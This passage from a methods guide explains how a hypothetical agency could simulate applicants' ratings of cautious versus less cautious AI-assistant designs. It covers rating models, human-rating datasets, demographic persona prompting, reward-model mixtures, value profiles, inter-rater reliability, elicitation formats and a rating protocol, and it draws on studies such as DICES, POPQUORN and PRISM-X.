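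The difference in behaviour is more certain than the contradiction between the two conclusions. With only 8 to 13 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Including the 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged gave the same pattern, but the groups were still small. The simulation also used only one model, from 2024, and a newer one might imitate people better.

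### People who keep the default

Of the 46 people who spent at least five minutes on the task, 16 left the first summary unchanged. Some may have liked it, and others may have found it good enough or not worth the trouble of changing. The instructions had also told them not to take too long. Gröner and Chiou call the habit of making only minimal changes *satisficing*, and their simulated participants showed little of it.

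This makes records of people's settings hard to interpret. If a chatbot has a caution setting and most users leave it at the default of 80, the average will be close to 80 whatever they would have liked. A company could separate the effect of the default from users' preferences by starting a random half of its new users at 40. If the two halves ended up with similar settings, those settings would reflect preferences, but if each half mostly stayed where it started, they would reflect the default.

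The agency can't run this test before launch, so it should use another product's settings as its knob policy only if that product's maker has run a similar test. It also should not assume that every simulated applicant would adjust a menu. If it offers one, the default level still matters, because many real applicants will probably never change it.

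## Estimating how strongly ratings respond

The agency's knob policy gives the level of caution each simulated applicant would like, but not how much they care about getting it. The agency also needs to measure this sensitivity, which is hard because other differences between raters can be mistaken for it.

### Severity, preference and sensitivity

Suppose four people rate three replies to the same question on a scale from 1 to 10. The replies differ only in caution.

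| | Caution 40 | Caution 60 | Caution 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Dan | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Ben is more severe than Ana and rates every reply two points lower. Carla prefers more caution than Ana. Dan prefers the same setting as Ana but is twice as sensitive. Ben, Carla and Dan all give lower ratings than Ana on average, so averages alone can't show how they differ. If they had rated only the first reply, Carla and Dan would have looked identical.

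Severity doesn't affect the agency's comparison of designs, because Ben rates both A and B two points lower. Preference and sensitivity do affect it, but most of what public datasets show about groups is their severity.

### The rating equation

Let person *i* belong to group *g* and rate a response whose caution lies *d* points from that person's preferred setting. A simple model of the rating is

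rating = α_g − β_g × *d* + *u*ᵢ + ε

- α_g, the group intercept, is the group's average rating for a response at the preferred setting.
- β_g, the group slope, is the average loss for each point of distance.
- *u*ᵢ, the personal deviation, is how much more generous or severe the person is than the rest of the group.
- ε is noise, such as a lapse of attention or a change of mood between two ratings.

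In the formula from the first section, *b* is now α_g + *u*ᵢ and *s* is β_g. Analysts often add one term to let people in the same group differ in sensitivity as well as severity, and another to account for some responses being better than others for reasons unrelated to caution. A *multilevel model* estimates all of these together and applies partial pooling to the personal deviations.

The agency has to measure distance from each person's own preference. In the flattening calculation, design B was 10 points further than design A from older applicants' average preference of 65, but only 6.8 points further, on average, from their individual preferences. If the agency measured every distance from 65, a true loss of 0.3 rating points per 10 points of distance would look like a loss of 0.2. Measuring from the average therefore makes a group whose members disagree more about the ideal setting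 seem less sensitive than it is.

### Ordered scales and thresholds

On many scales, the answers are not necessarily evenly spaced. For example, "unsure" may be closer to "unsafe" than to "safe". An ordinal model therefore applies the rating equation to a hidden score and estimates the cutoffs at which people switch from one answer to the next. In a *probit* model, the noise in this score has a standard deviation of 1.

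The same change in the hidden score then has different effects at different points on the scale. An increase of 0.5 raises a 50% chance of answering "unsafe" to 69%, but raises a 5% chance only to 13%. Without such a model, a severe rater who already gives almost everything the lowest mark will seem insensitive, because most of their ratings cannot go any lower.

Some harms have a threshold. An applicant may not care whether an answer contains one caveat or three, but may be furious if a missing one costs them their coverage. The loss is then

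loss = β × max(0, *h* − *t*ᵢ)

where *h* is the amount of harm and *t*ᵢ the amount that the person tolerates. If any breach is equally bad, the loss is a fixed number of points above the threshold and zero below it.

Group averages can hide such thresholds. Suppose each applicant lowers their rating by three points once caution falls below a personal minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly between 20 and 80. As caution falls from 80 to 20, the group's average rating drops steadily, by half a point for every 10 points of caution lost, even though each applicant's rating drops all at once.

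### Datasets in which many people rated the same items

To separate these terms, a team needs data in which each person rated many items and many people rated each item. Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item. DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*) has far more, for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. POPQUORN (Pei and Jurgens, 2023, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*) used samples of raters that matched the US population on sex, age and race. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose prompts on which people were likely to disagree.

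| | Items | People | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 104 in the US, who each rated every conversation | Safe, unsure, unsafe |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 in the US and India, with 60 to 70 per conversation | Safe, unsure, unsafe |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262, with about 9 per comment | 1 to 5 |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 3,718 emails | 506, with about 7 per email | 1 to 5 |
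| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100, who each rated every prompt | 0 to 100 |

DICES raters answered 16 or 24 questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any question made the overall rating "unsafe". Experts labelled many conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme. A slope estimated from these labels would measure how strongly ratings respond to harm, rather than to distance from a preferred setting.

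*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people of different genders, ages and ethnicities to rate, from 0 to 4, how harmful AI-generated images were to them and how harmful the images might be to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters gave lower scores for harm to themselves than for harm to others. The agency should therefore ask applicants how well an answer suits them, not how well it would suit people in general.

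Having many raters also makes comparisons more reliable. In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) ran simulations based on DICES and other datasets and found that a thousand ratings or fewer could be enough to tell two models apart, if more than ten people rated each item and the comparison used the full distribution of answers. Their simulations don't yet account for a severe rater scoring many items, so the real requirement may be higher.

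### Differences between groups

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel probit models to both parts of DICES. The table below converts the estimates from their model without interactions into probabilities. Each row starts from a conversation that a typical member of the reference group has a 40% chance of calling unsafe.

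| Group | Reference group | Chance of "unsafe" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation X or older | Generation Z | 20% | 17–25% |
| Women | Men | 49% | 39–58% |
| Black | White | 45% | 31–61% |
| East Asian | White | 19% | 10–30% |
| South Asian | White | 81% | 70–89% |

The paper's coefficients, plots and discussion all show that older raters called fewer conversations unsafe, though the effect is reversed in one passage. The high figure for South Asian raters may partly reflect a difference between countries, since DICES recruited in India and the model had no separate term for location.

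When ethnicity was allowed to interact with the other traits, the estimated gap between women and men differed by ethnicity. If men have a 40% chance of answering "unsafe", the estimate for women of the same ethnicity is 50% for White women, 67% for South Asian women and 22% for East Asian women. But the data included just 24 East Asian raters, and the interaction for South Asian women could be zero. The share of variance explained stayed at 60% when the interactions were added.

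An overall trend may not hold for a particular item. The youngest DICES raters usually call conversations unsafe more often than the oldest do, but for one conversation that mentions a "lynching tree", 55% of the youngest and 67% of the oldest called it unsafe. So did 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters.

All these figures describe severity. To measure sensitivity, Homan and colleagues compared raters' reactions to benign and extreme conversations. Between the two, the estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose by 11 percentage points among White women and by 33 points, from 20% to 53%, among Indigenous women. However, the study had only ten Indigenous raters, men and women combined. Black, East Asian and South Asian raters did not differ clearly from White raters in sensitivity.

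Individuals differed more in severity than in sensitivity. For White raters, going from a benign to an extreme conversation raised the hidden score by about 0.57, while the standard deviation of personal severity was 0.85, even after accounting for demographics. A fairly severe rater was therefore more likely to object to a benign conversation than an average rater was to an extreme one.

The models allowed the effect of harm to vary by person and by ethnicity, but not by age. Therefore, although DICES shows that older raters are less severe, it doesn't show whether they are more or less sensitive to harm, which is what the agency needs to know.

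The POPQUORN estimates are also about severity. They are differences on a scale from 1 to 5, after accounting for the item.

| Group | Reference group | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 to 54 | Aged 18 to 25 | −0.14 | +0.31 |
| Aged 60 to 64 | Aged 18 to 25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Women | Men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Black | Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.41 | +0.06 |
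| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 | −0.14 |

Black participants rated comments as more offensive but emails as more polite, so they may have used higher numbers on both scales. A group that was harsher in general would have rated the emails as less polite.

These estimates are less certain than they appear, because the models had no term for the individual rater and so counted 50 ratings from one person as ratings from 50 people. If lasting differences between people account for a fifth of the variation left after accounting for the item, the standard errors should be about 3.3 times as large. Even the difference of 0.31 in offensiveness for people aged 60 to 64 could then be chance. Results also vary with the sample and the analysis. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports that in a subset of 1,000 offensiveness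 ratings, men gave an average of 1.77 and women 1.58. That difference is significant, but it is absent from the full regression.

In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Adding combinations of traits raised the traits' share to 6.9%, but that model used 24 predictors for only 100 people and had no term for the individual. With 100 people, 24 random traits would appear to explain about a quarter of the differences between them. Some traits changed how strongly people reacted to particular harms, such as harm to children, but only slightly.

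### The ecological fallacy

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each member. Older raters in DICES were clearly less severe on average. But if we pick a rater from the oldest group and one from the youngest who are alike in their other traits, the older one will be less severe only about 67% of the time.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help predict individual ratings. The model learned separately from each of 5,002 Americans who had judged whether online comments were toxic. Adding components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and assigning people to groups at random worked about as well.

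That model already had examples of each person's ratings, which might have made demographics redundant. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested predictions for people whose ratings their model had never seen. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including DICES-350 and both POPQUORN tasks. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people in the training data, but adding an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. Demographics made almost no difference to predictions for new people.

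The earlier improvement came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. The model had apparently used the traits to identify individuals rather than to learn how groups rate. This matters to the agency because every applicant will be new to its simulation.

A person's own past ratings are much more useful. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found that they improved predictions on all four of their large datasets, including DICES. Demographics helped substantially only in a survey of political opinions. The study also used a language model to infer descriptions of people's values from their past ratings. On DICES, sorting people into two groups based on these descriptions kept 60% of the useful information about them. The two groups might largely be severe and lenient raters, but the study did not test this.

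The agency can still use group slopes to estimate *θ*, which is an average over applicants. A shift of 0.2 points in a group's mean can change which design wins even if it hardly helps to predict anyone's rating. But the agency should not expect to infer an applicant's sensitivity from the persona's age. Demographic prompting has the same problem.

### The agency's sensitivities

Suppose the agency estimates that older applicants lose 0.3 rating points per 10 points of distance and younger applicants lose 0.2. Caution matters only for some prompts, since a question about the helpline's opening hours, for example, leaves little to hedge. Where it matters, an applicant with the group's average preference loses the following amounts.

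| | Older applicants | Younger applicants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred caution | 65 | 55 | |
| Loss from design A (caution 80) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Loss from design B (caution 40) | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.525 |

Design A leads by 0.30 among older applicants and trails by 0.20 among younger ones, so it leads by 0.05 overall. Without the difference in sensitivity, the designs would tie, as before.

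In the table, everyone in a group also has the same preference. If preferences within each group instead vary with a standard deviation of 20, A's lead among older applicants falls to 0.20, its deficit among younger applicants falls to 0.14, and its overall lead falls to about 0.03.

Differences in sensitivity within a group can change the result even if the average stays the same. Suppose older applicants who want more caution than their group's average lose 0.4 per 10 points, while those who want less lose 0.2. The average is still 0.3, but A's lead among older applicants rises from 0.20 to 0.45 because the people who favour A now care more about the choice. The agency should therefore check whether preference and sensitivity are related before it draws them independently.

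### Borrowing a slope

The agency has no ratings from applicants, so it has to take its slopes from another study. It should first convert them to its own scale. A drop of 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to about 0.23 on a scale from 1 to 10, if people use both scales in the same way.

It is harder to tell whether the slopes apply to a different task or country. In POPQUORN, group differences changed between two tasks in which Americans rated short texts. Hispanic participants gave much lower offensiveness scores than Asian participants but similar politeness scores.

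Within DICES, the gap between South Asian and White raters also widened by 1.2 on the hidden score between the first and third rounds of data collection. The third round contained more harmful conversations, so Homan and colleagues suspected that raters of colour were more sensitive to harm. But when they tested this with the experts' harm labels, South Asian raters' slope was only slightly steeper. The third round also recruited only in the US, so the wider gap may have more to do with who took part.

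A borrowed slope therefore needs a wider margin of error than the original study reported. If that study's standard error is *e*, and slopes for the same group typically vary between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, the uncertainty for the new task is

√(*e*² + τ²)

Suppose the agency takes its slopes from a study of a tax assistant in another country, where each slope had a standard error of 0.04. With the groups' average preferences, A's lead is half the difference between the two slopes. If the agency ignored the change of task, it would estimate a probability of about 96% that A is ahead. If slopes vary between tasks with a standard deviation τ of 0.1, each slope's standard error grows to 0.108 and the probability falls to 74%. A team with ratings from several tasks can estimate τ. A team with ratings from only one has to guess, and should try several values.

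This calculation assumes that the errors in the two slopes are independent. If people care half as much about caution in an insurance assistant as in a tax assistant, both slopes halve and A still wins, by half the margin. The agency should therefore look for studies that measured both age groups on the same task. Taking one slope from a study of pensioners and the other from a study of students would mix the effect of age with every other difference between the studies.

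## Producing the ratings

Each of the agency's simulated applicants now has a topic, a preferred level of caution and a sensitivity. The agency still needs a way to produce an applicant's score for an answer. The table compares five methods. For the costs, suppose that both designs have answered 200 test questions, for 400 answers in total, and that each of 2,000 simulated applicants rates both designs' answers to one question.

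| Method | Inputs | How it produces a score | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit equation | Preferences, sensitivities and a scorer for each knob | Measures the answer's settings and subtracts a penalty for their distance from the preferred ones | 400 scoring calls | Overlooks anything that has no knob |
| Language model with a persona | A description of each applicant | The model reads the description and the answer, then gives a rating | 4,000 calls | Stereotypes groups and varies too little within them |
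| Mixture of reward models | Several existing models that score answers | Adds up their scores, with different weights for each applicant | 4,000 scores from ten models, after which extra applicants are free | Invents tastes that belong to no known group |
| Past ratings or a value profile | Ratings or a questionnaire from real people | A language model predicts how the same person would rate a new answer | The human data, then 4,000 calls | Cannot cover people who have supplied nothing |
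| Fine-tuned model | Thousands of human ratings | Training adjusts the model until it predicts them | The human data and training, then 4,000 calls | Learns the habits of its raters, which may not carry over to a new task |

### The explicit equation

The rating equation makes every assumption visible, so a reader who doubts that older applicants lose 0.3 points per 10 points of distance can change the figure to 0.2 and see at once whether design A still wins.

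The equation can't process text, so each answer needs a numerical caution score. The design's nominal setting isn't enough, because a design set to 80 may produce some answers at 60 and others at 95. The agency therefore needs a scorer for caution, such as a language model with a detailed rubric. If it adds length and bluntness as adjustable settings, it needs scorers for those too. Bluntness is harder to score than length, which can simply be counted.

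Scoring errors can change which design wins. If the scorer gives design B's answers a caution of 50 instead of their true 40, then with the average preferences and sensitivities from the previous section, B's loss falls from 0.75 to 0.45 among older applicants and from 0.30 to 0.10 among younger ones. B then beats A by 0.20 points overall, when it should lose by 0.05. Before relying on the scorer, the agency should have people label some answers from both designs to check whether the scorer's errors differ between them.

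### What demographics add to a persona

A language model with a persona needs no scorers, since it reads the whole answer, but it may not use the persona accurately. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographics of real survey respondents. None predicted individual answers better than the best conventional method based on the same kind of data. The models also relied far too much on demographics. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. Adding detail to the personas may not help, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that richer personas did not make models faithful to particular people.

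These were survey questions. For rating texts, earlier studies usually compared a prompt without demographics to one with a single trait or every trait at once, with mixed results. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, July 2026) tested every combination in between. It used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and five datasets that record each rater's traits, including both POPQUORN tasks. It measured agreement by accuracy on the emotion task and by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, on the others.

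| Task | Traits available | Models that did best with no traits | One of the larger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 8 | 1 of 5 | Qwen rose from 0.157 to 0.294 with age, LGBTQ status and importance of religion |
| Sentiment | 9 | 2 of 5 | Gains were modest |
| Politeness | 5 | 4 of 5 | DeepSeek fell from 0.244 to 0.101 with race |
| Offensiveness | 5 | 3 of 5 | Gemma fell from 0.248 to 0.152 with age |
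| Emotion | 7 | 2 of 5 | Mistral's accuracy rose by 12.9 percentage points with age |

The full set of traits never gave the best result. Where demographics helped, agreement was usually highest with one to three traits, though DeepSeek did best on sentiment with five. In about half of the 25 combinations of model and task, the best prompt included no traits.

The peak in agreement at one to three traits may be partly luck. With eight traits, 92 prompts use one to three of them and only one uses all eight, so a short prompt is more likely to get the highest score by chance. But luck doesn't explain why adding a single trait often lowered agreement. Adding race alone to the politeness prompt, for example, lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

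It was also hard to predict which trait would help, because traits that mattered more to human ratings did not reliably improve the prompt. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that a trait helps when its subgroups react to the same words in similar ways, because a model can then follow one consistent signal. But this doesn't explain why gender alone was Llama's best prompt on sentiment, where men and women reacted to words in more opposed ways than the subgroups of any other trait. So a team has to test each trait against human ratings from a similar task. The study used only English texts, and larger models may behave differently.

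### Whom demographic prompts help and hurt

An average gain can hide losses for some groups. In September 2026, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* compared 23 open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to 971 people who had made 43,402 judgments of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. For each text, the researchers measured how closely a model's distribution of ratings matched a demographic group's, with and without the group's profile in the prompt. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

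Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 models also trained to follow instructions, a profile helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The harm to these instruction-tuned models was greatest on offensiveness. The first two columns of numbers below are differences in mean rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

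| Profile | Group's real difference from the average rater | Shift in the models' ratings | Change in match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |

A model predicted Black raters' ratings less accurately when told to answer as a Black rater than when given no identity. Accuracy fell by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the predicted ratings one step further from the real ones on the five-point scale. The largest drop in the study was 0.087, for Black women. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average rater did, but the models predicted that they would be more easily offended.

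Profiles brought the models' politeness ratings closer to people's, mostly because they tended to raise ratings that had been much too low (0.38 against 0.58 from people). Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings of the emails in the direction in which that group really differed. A team that sees agreement improve after adding "aged 58" should therefore also compare the new ratings with those of younger people. If the match with younger people improves just as much, the profile has corrected a general bias without making the ratings reflect age.

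Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did. Base models gained an average of 0.014, too little to make up for starting 0.077 behind the instruction-tuned models.

The most relevant result for the agency is that no age bracket reliably affected instruction-tuned models. Stating an applicant's age will probably not produce older people's preferences, which is another reason to include the drawn level of caution in the persona.

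### Mixtures of reward models

A *reward model* is a program that developers train on people's comparisons of answers so that it can score new ones. Instead of describing a person to a language model, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built simulated users from ten such models:

rating = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*R*₁₀

Here *R*₁ to *R*₁₀ are the scores that the reward models give an answer, and the weights *w* add up to one. Each user's weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A small Dirichlet parameter puts nearly all of most users' weight on a single reward model, while a large one gives all users similar weights. At the main setting of 0.05, the squared weights add up to 0.7 on average, compared with 1 if one model had all the weight and 0.1 if all ten had equal weight. Most users therefore have most of their weight on one or two models.

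The simulated users disagreed much more than personas did. Each of 1,000 users chose the best of eight answers to each prompt, and a majority chose the same answer for about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues used 1,000 personas, that figure was close to 90%. However, they used a single reward model for all the personas, and it may have ignored much of the persona text.

More disagreement is not necessarily more realistic. On the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected, the simulated population matched 59 of 60 demographic groups better than earlier language models did, but sometimes only slightly. For Black Americans, it scored 0.833, compared with 0.823 for ada, a small early OpenAI model. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users depict human behaviour faithfully. They built them to test personalisation methods, and such tests need varied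 users more than representative ones.

The agency cannot tell which weights belong to older applicants. It could use the mixture to check whether A still leads under very different tastes, but not to estimate *θ*.

### Past ratings, value profiles and fine-tuning

As the previous section showed, a person's past ratings are usually a better guide than demographics. Sorensen and colleagues tested two ways of giving such ratings to a model:

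1. Take some of a person's ratings and set the rest aside.
2. Either show the ratings to a model directly or have another language model summarise the values behind them in a written *value profile*, such as "high tolerance for offensive language".
3. Have the model predict the ratings that were set aside.

Showing the ratings directly worked better than using value profiles, but the profiles kept more than 70% of the benefit and usually beat demographics. A person can also read and correct a profile, unlike a list of ratings.

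The quality of a profile depends on the model that writes it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's profiles helped on all four large datasets, but those written by two smaller models did not help on DICES. The profiles also changed predictions in sensible ways. Given two profiles and two predicted distributions, a language model matched them correctly 80 to 96% of the time, though the researchers chose the pairs with the largest differences.

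A questionnaire can replace past ratings. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 959 Americans rated how much they resembled the people in 57 short descriptions. The researchers turned the answers into scores on 19 values, each relative to the person's own average, so that someone who agrees with everything doesn't appear to value everything. They kept 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. These profiles are useful for finding answers that upset somebody, but an average over them would not describe the US population.

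Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters to predict people's ratings, training it on half of the raters and testing it on the other half. Its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that ratings it gave a 70% chance occurred about 70% of the time. The researchers went through the training data only once to preserve this calibration. Results were clear on the four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings and noisy on the two with fewer than 10,000.

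The agency has no such ratings, and a model fine-tuned on ratings from another task would have the same weakness as a borrowed slope.

### When people barely agree

These methods are usually judged by how well they agree with people. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) shows why that agreement needs a definition. The study examined which combinations of policies would reduce harms from AI in the news, such as political manipulation. A program rewrote short stories about those harms as if certain policies were in force. There were too many combinations for people to rate, so the program also estimated how severe, widespread and plausible members of the public would find the harms in the rewritten stories.

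To fit the ratings, the researchers used 234 stories, each scored by six or seven lay people. These raters barely agreed with one another; their average reliability was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers tried several OpenAI models and many prompts, and settled on o3-mini, which they did not fine-tune. In a single call, the model simulated five judges, including a venture capitalist and a concerned citizen, and the program combined the judges' scores in the way that best matched the lay raters' average scores.

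For the final test, 109 new participants rated 18 stories, with about 36 people rating each story. The model's scores correlated with the participants' average ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility.

These correlations look impossible next to a reliability of 0.07, but averaging explains them. If the ratings of two people correlate at ρ, the average of *k* people has a reliability of

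*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

and even a program that knew the true average for every story could correlate with the observed one only at the square root of this. If we treat 0.07 as ρ, the limits are as follows.

| Compared with | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| The average of 6 or 7 people | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| The average of 36 people | 0.73 | 0.85 |

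This probably explains why the model did better on the test than on the stories used to develop the prompt. Barnett and colleagues also found that the model's errors grew as people disagreed more. With only 18 stories, the estimates are rough, and a 95% interval for the severity correlation runs from about 0.52 to 0.92.

A demand for "80% agreement with humans" therefore means little until a team says which humans and how many per answer. If two applicants' ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.07, a program that predicts the same score for everyone can't predict individual ratings well, and a correlation below 0.8 may still be as good as the data allow. A high correlation with the average doesn't show that a simulation represents any particular person. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the average expected for people with a given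 profile, but at 0.28 with the actual person's answers. Real people's answers correlated with that average at 0.44, so Gemini's answers matched the group average more closely than real people's did.

This can be an advantage for a team that only wants group averages. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that language models often estimate a group's average judgment better than human annotators do, even annotators from that group. They attribute this partly to the models' low variance, not to any lived experience. An older applicant's guess about other older applicants, for example, is influenced by that person's own views. But the argument depends on the model's estimates for the group having little bias, and the results for Black raters show that this may not be true.

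### Getting ratings with a realistic spread

When asked directly for a number, language models tend to use only part of the scale. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated consumers' responses with 9,300 real responses to 57 personal care products. People mostly rated their likelihood of buying at 4 or 5 out of 5, while the models mostly gave 3. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which simulated website users, ratings instead clustered at the top two points of the scale regardless of the question.

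Maier and colleagues, who work at a consultancy and at Colgate-Palmolive, proposed asking for words first:

1. The simulated consumer writes a sentence or two about whether they would buy the product.
2. A program converts this text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It compares the list with those for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.
4. Each point receives a probability in proportion to the similarity.

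With GPT-4o, this raised the similarity between simulated and real distributions from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. The ranking of products also improved, from 80% to 90% of the highest correlation that the noise in the human data allowed.

Simulated ratings can match the distribution of real ratings and still rank products poorly. When the researchers removed all demographics from Gemini's prompt, the similarity between the two distributions rose to 0.91, but the correlation between the simulated and real product rankings fell from 92% of the maximum possible to 50%. Gemini's ratings were generally high, like those of the real consumers, but no longer distinguished well between products. This also supports including demographics in prompts, at least where income and age affect what people buy.

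A cheaper option is to ask the model for the whole distribution, such as the percentage of older applicants who would give each score. This takes one call instead of one per person, as Özkan (2026) points out in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*. The agency would need 800 calls, one for each answer and age group. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers, using ten open models and 32 million simulated responses to political surveys. Asking for probabilities gave the best match with groups, while making the model choose one option was usually best for individuals. Reading the probabilities of the model's next word, a common shortcut, did poorly and often gave different answers when the order or labels of the options changed.

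Minority answers can also disappear when personas choose answers instead of giving probabilities. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), Doudkin, who works for an AI company, had panels of up to 500 personas tick every option that applied to them. In the main comparisons, 66 of 128 options got no ticks. With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. When Doudkin asked for probabilities instead, no option was empty. But the probabilities need checking, because on a question that allowed at most two choices, two models' percentages added up to 620 and 760, compared with 192 for real people.

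The best format also depends on the model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models usually describe a distribution better than they reproduce it one answer at a time, while the reverse tends to hold for models fine-tuned on behavioural data.

### A rating protocol

The agency can combine these findings in the following procedure.

1. **Fix the prompt before seeing any results.** Write down the model version, prompt, scale, number of draws and rules for excluding answers. Develop the prompt on other answers than those being compared. Someone who tries ten prompts on designs A and B can probably find one that favours either.
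2. **Use a different model family from the one being judged.** Models may prefer text like their own. Barnett and colleagues used o3-mini both to rewrite the stories and to rate them, then repeated the ratings with two Claude models. Claude's scores were lower, but the estimated effects of the policies did not differ significantly. That check is less reassuring for two designs that run on different models, because a preference for one of them would not cancel out.
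3. **Randomise the order.** Hide which design wrote each answer. If the rater sees both answers, show each one first half the time, since position can affect the verdict. Reverse the scale in half of the prompts as well.
4. **Match the format to the estimand.** For a group average, ask for a distribution and check that it adds up to 100%. For individual applicants, ask for one choice, or for a written reaction that a program maps to the scale. The mapping needs its own check against people. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a language model that sorted written answers into categories agreed with an expert at a kappa of 0.66.
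5. **Allow "don't know".** Barnett and colleagues told their judges to give a plausibility of 3.0 when they could not tell, and the program discarded only policies that scored below 3. Uncertain cases therefore passed. *Value Faces* (2026), which rates people's values from their conversations, instead uses a separate code for "no data" and leaves those cases out when it compares raters. The agency should report how often each design produces a "don't know", because leaving out many of one design's answers could bias the comparison.
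6. **Draw several ratings, but don't count them as people.** In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 20 ratings from the same persona had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points on a five-point scale, while 30 real people differed by 0.83 on the item examined. Repeated draws show how stable the model is, not how much applicants disagree. The agency could take five draws per applicant and answer, average them, and treat the result as one rating.
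7. **Run the same prompt without a persona.** In Doudkin's main comparisons, simply asking a model what share of the population would tick each option was more accurate than the panels of single-choice personas all nine times, with an average error of 6.3 percentage points instead of 12.4. If the agency's simulated applicants do no better than such a question, the personas are adding nothing to the estimate.

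## How closely simulated raters match real people

The agency has no ratings from applicants to check its simulation against, so it must rely on studies that gave the same task to real people and to simulations of them. PRISM-X is closest to the agency's case because its participants judged AI assistants. Most of the other studies used survey questions.

### One experiment, run twice

For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited people from the PRISM dataset back after two years. The 530 who took part, from 52 countries, each talked with four AI models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings but adapted to each participant. The fourth had a description of the participant in its instructions. Participants completed four rounds in random order: one on any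 subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on emotional wellbeing. They ranked the models after each round.

The researchers then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant. Each persona contained the participant's demographics and what they had written about their values and how an AI should behave. GPT-4o ranked either the participant's real transcripts or conversations of its own. The comparison covers 1,855 rounds from 497 people.

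| | Correlation with people's overall scores for the four models | Average agreement with a participant's ranking (Kendall's τ) | Identified the participant's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, real transcripts | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The participants themselves | | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Chance | | 0 | 25% |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.22 means that GPT-4o agreed with the participant on about 61% of pairs, and a τ of 0.11 means about 56%. Guessing would give 50%. The participants' own figures compare their rankings with the 0–100 scores they gave the same conversations in the same session. They would probably have agreed with themselves less if they had repeated the ranking weeks later, so GPT-4o may be somewhat closer to the achievable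 limit than the table suggests.

GPT-4o reproduced the overall standing of the four models almost perfectly, though a high correlation is easier to reach with so few models. It got the order right when it held its own conversations. When it read the real transcripts, it swapped the top two models, both trained on PRISM ratings, but people's rankings did not clearly separate those two either.

GPT-4o did much worse at predicting individuals. Judging from the odds that Kirk and colleagues report, people ranked the individually adapted model first in about a third of rounds, so a program that always picked that model would have done about as well as GPT-4o did with its own conversations.

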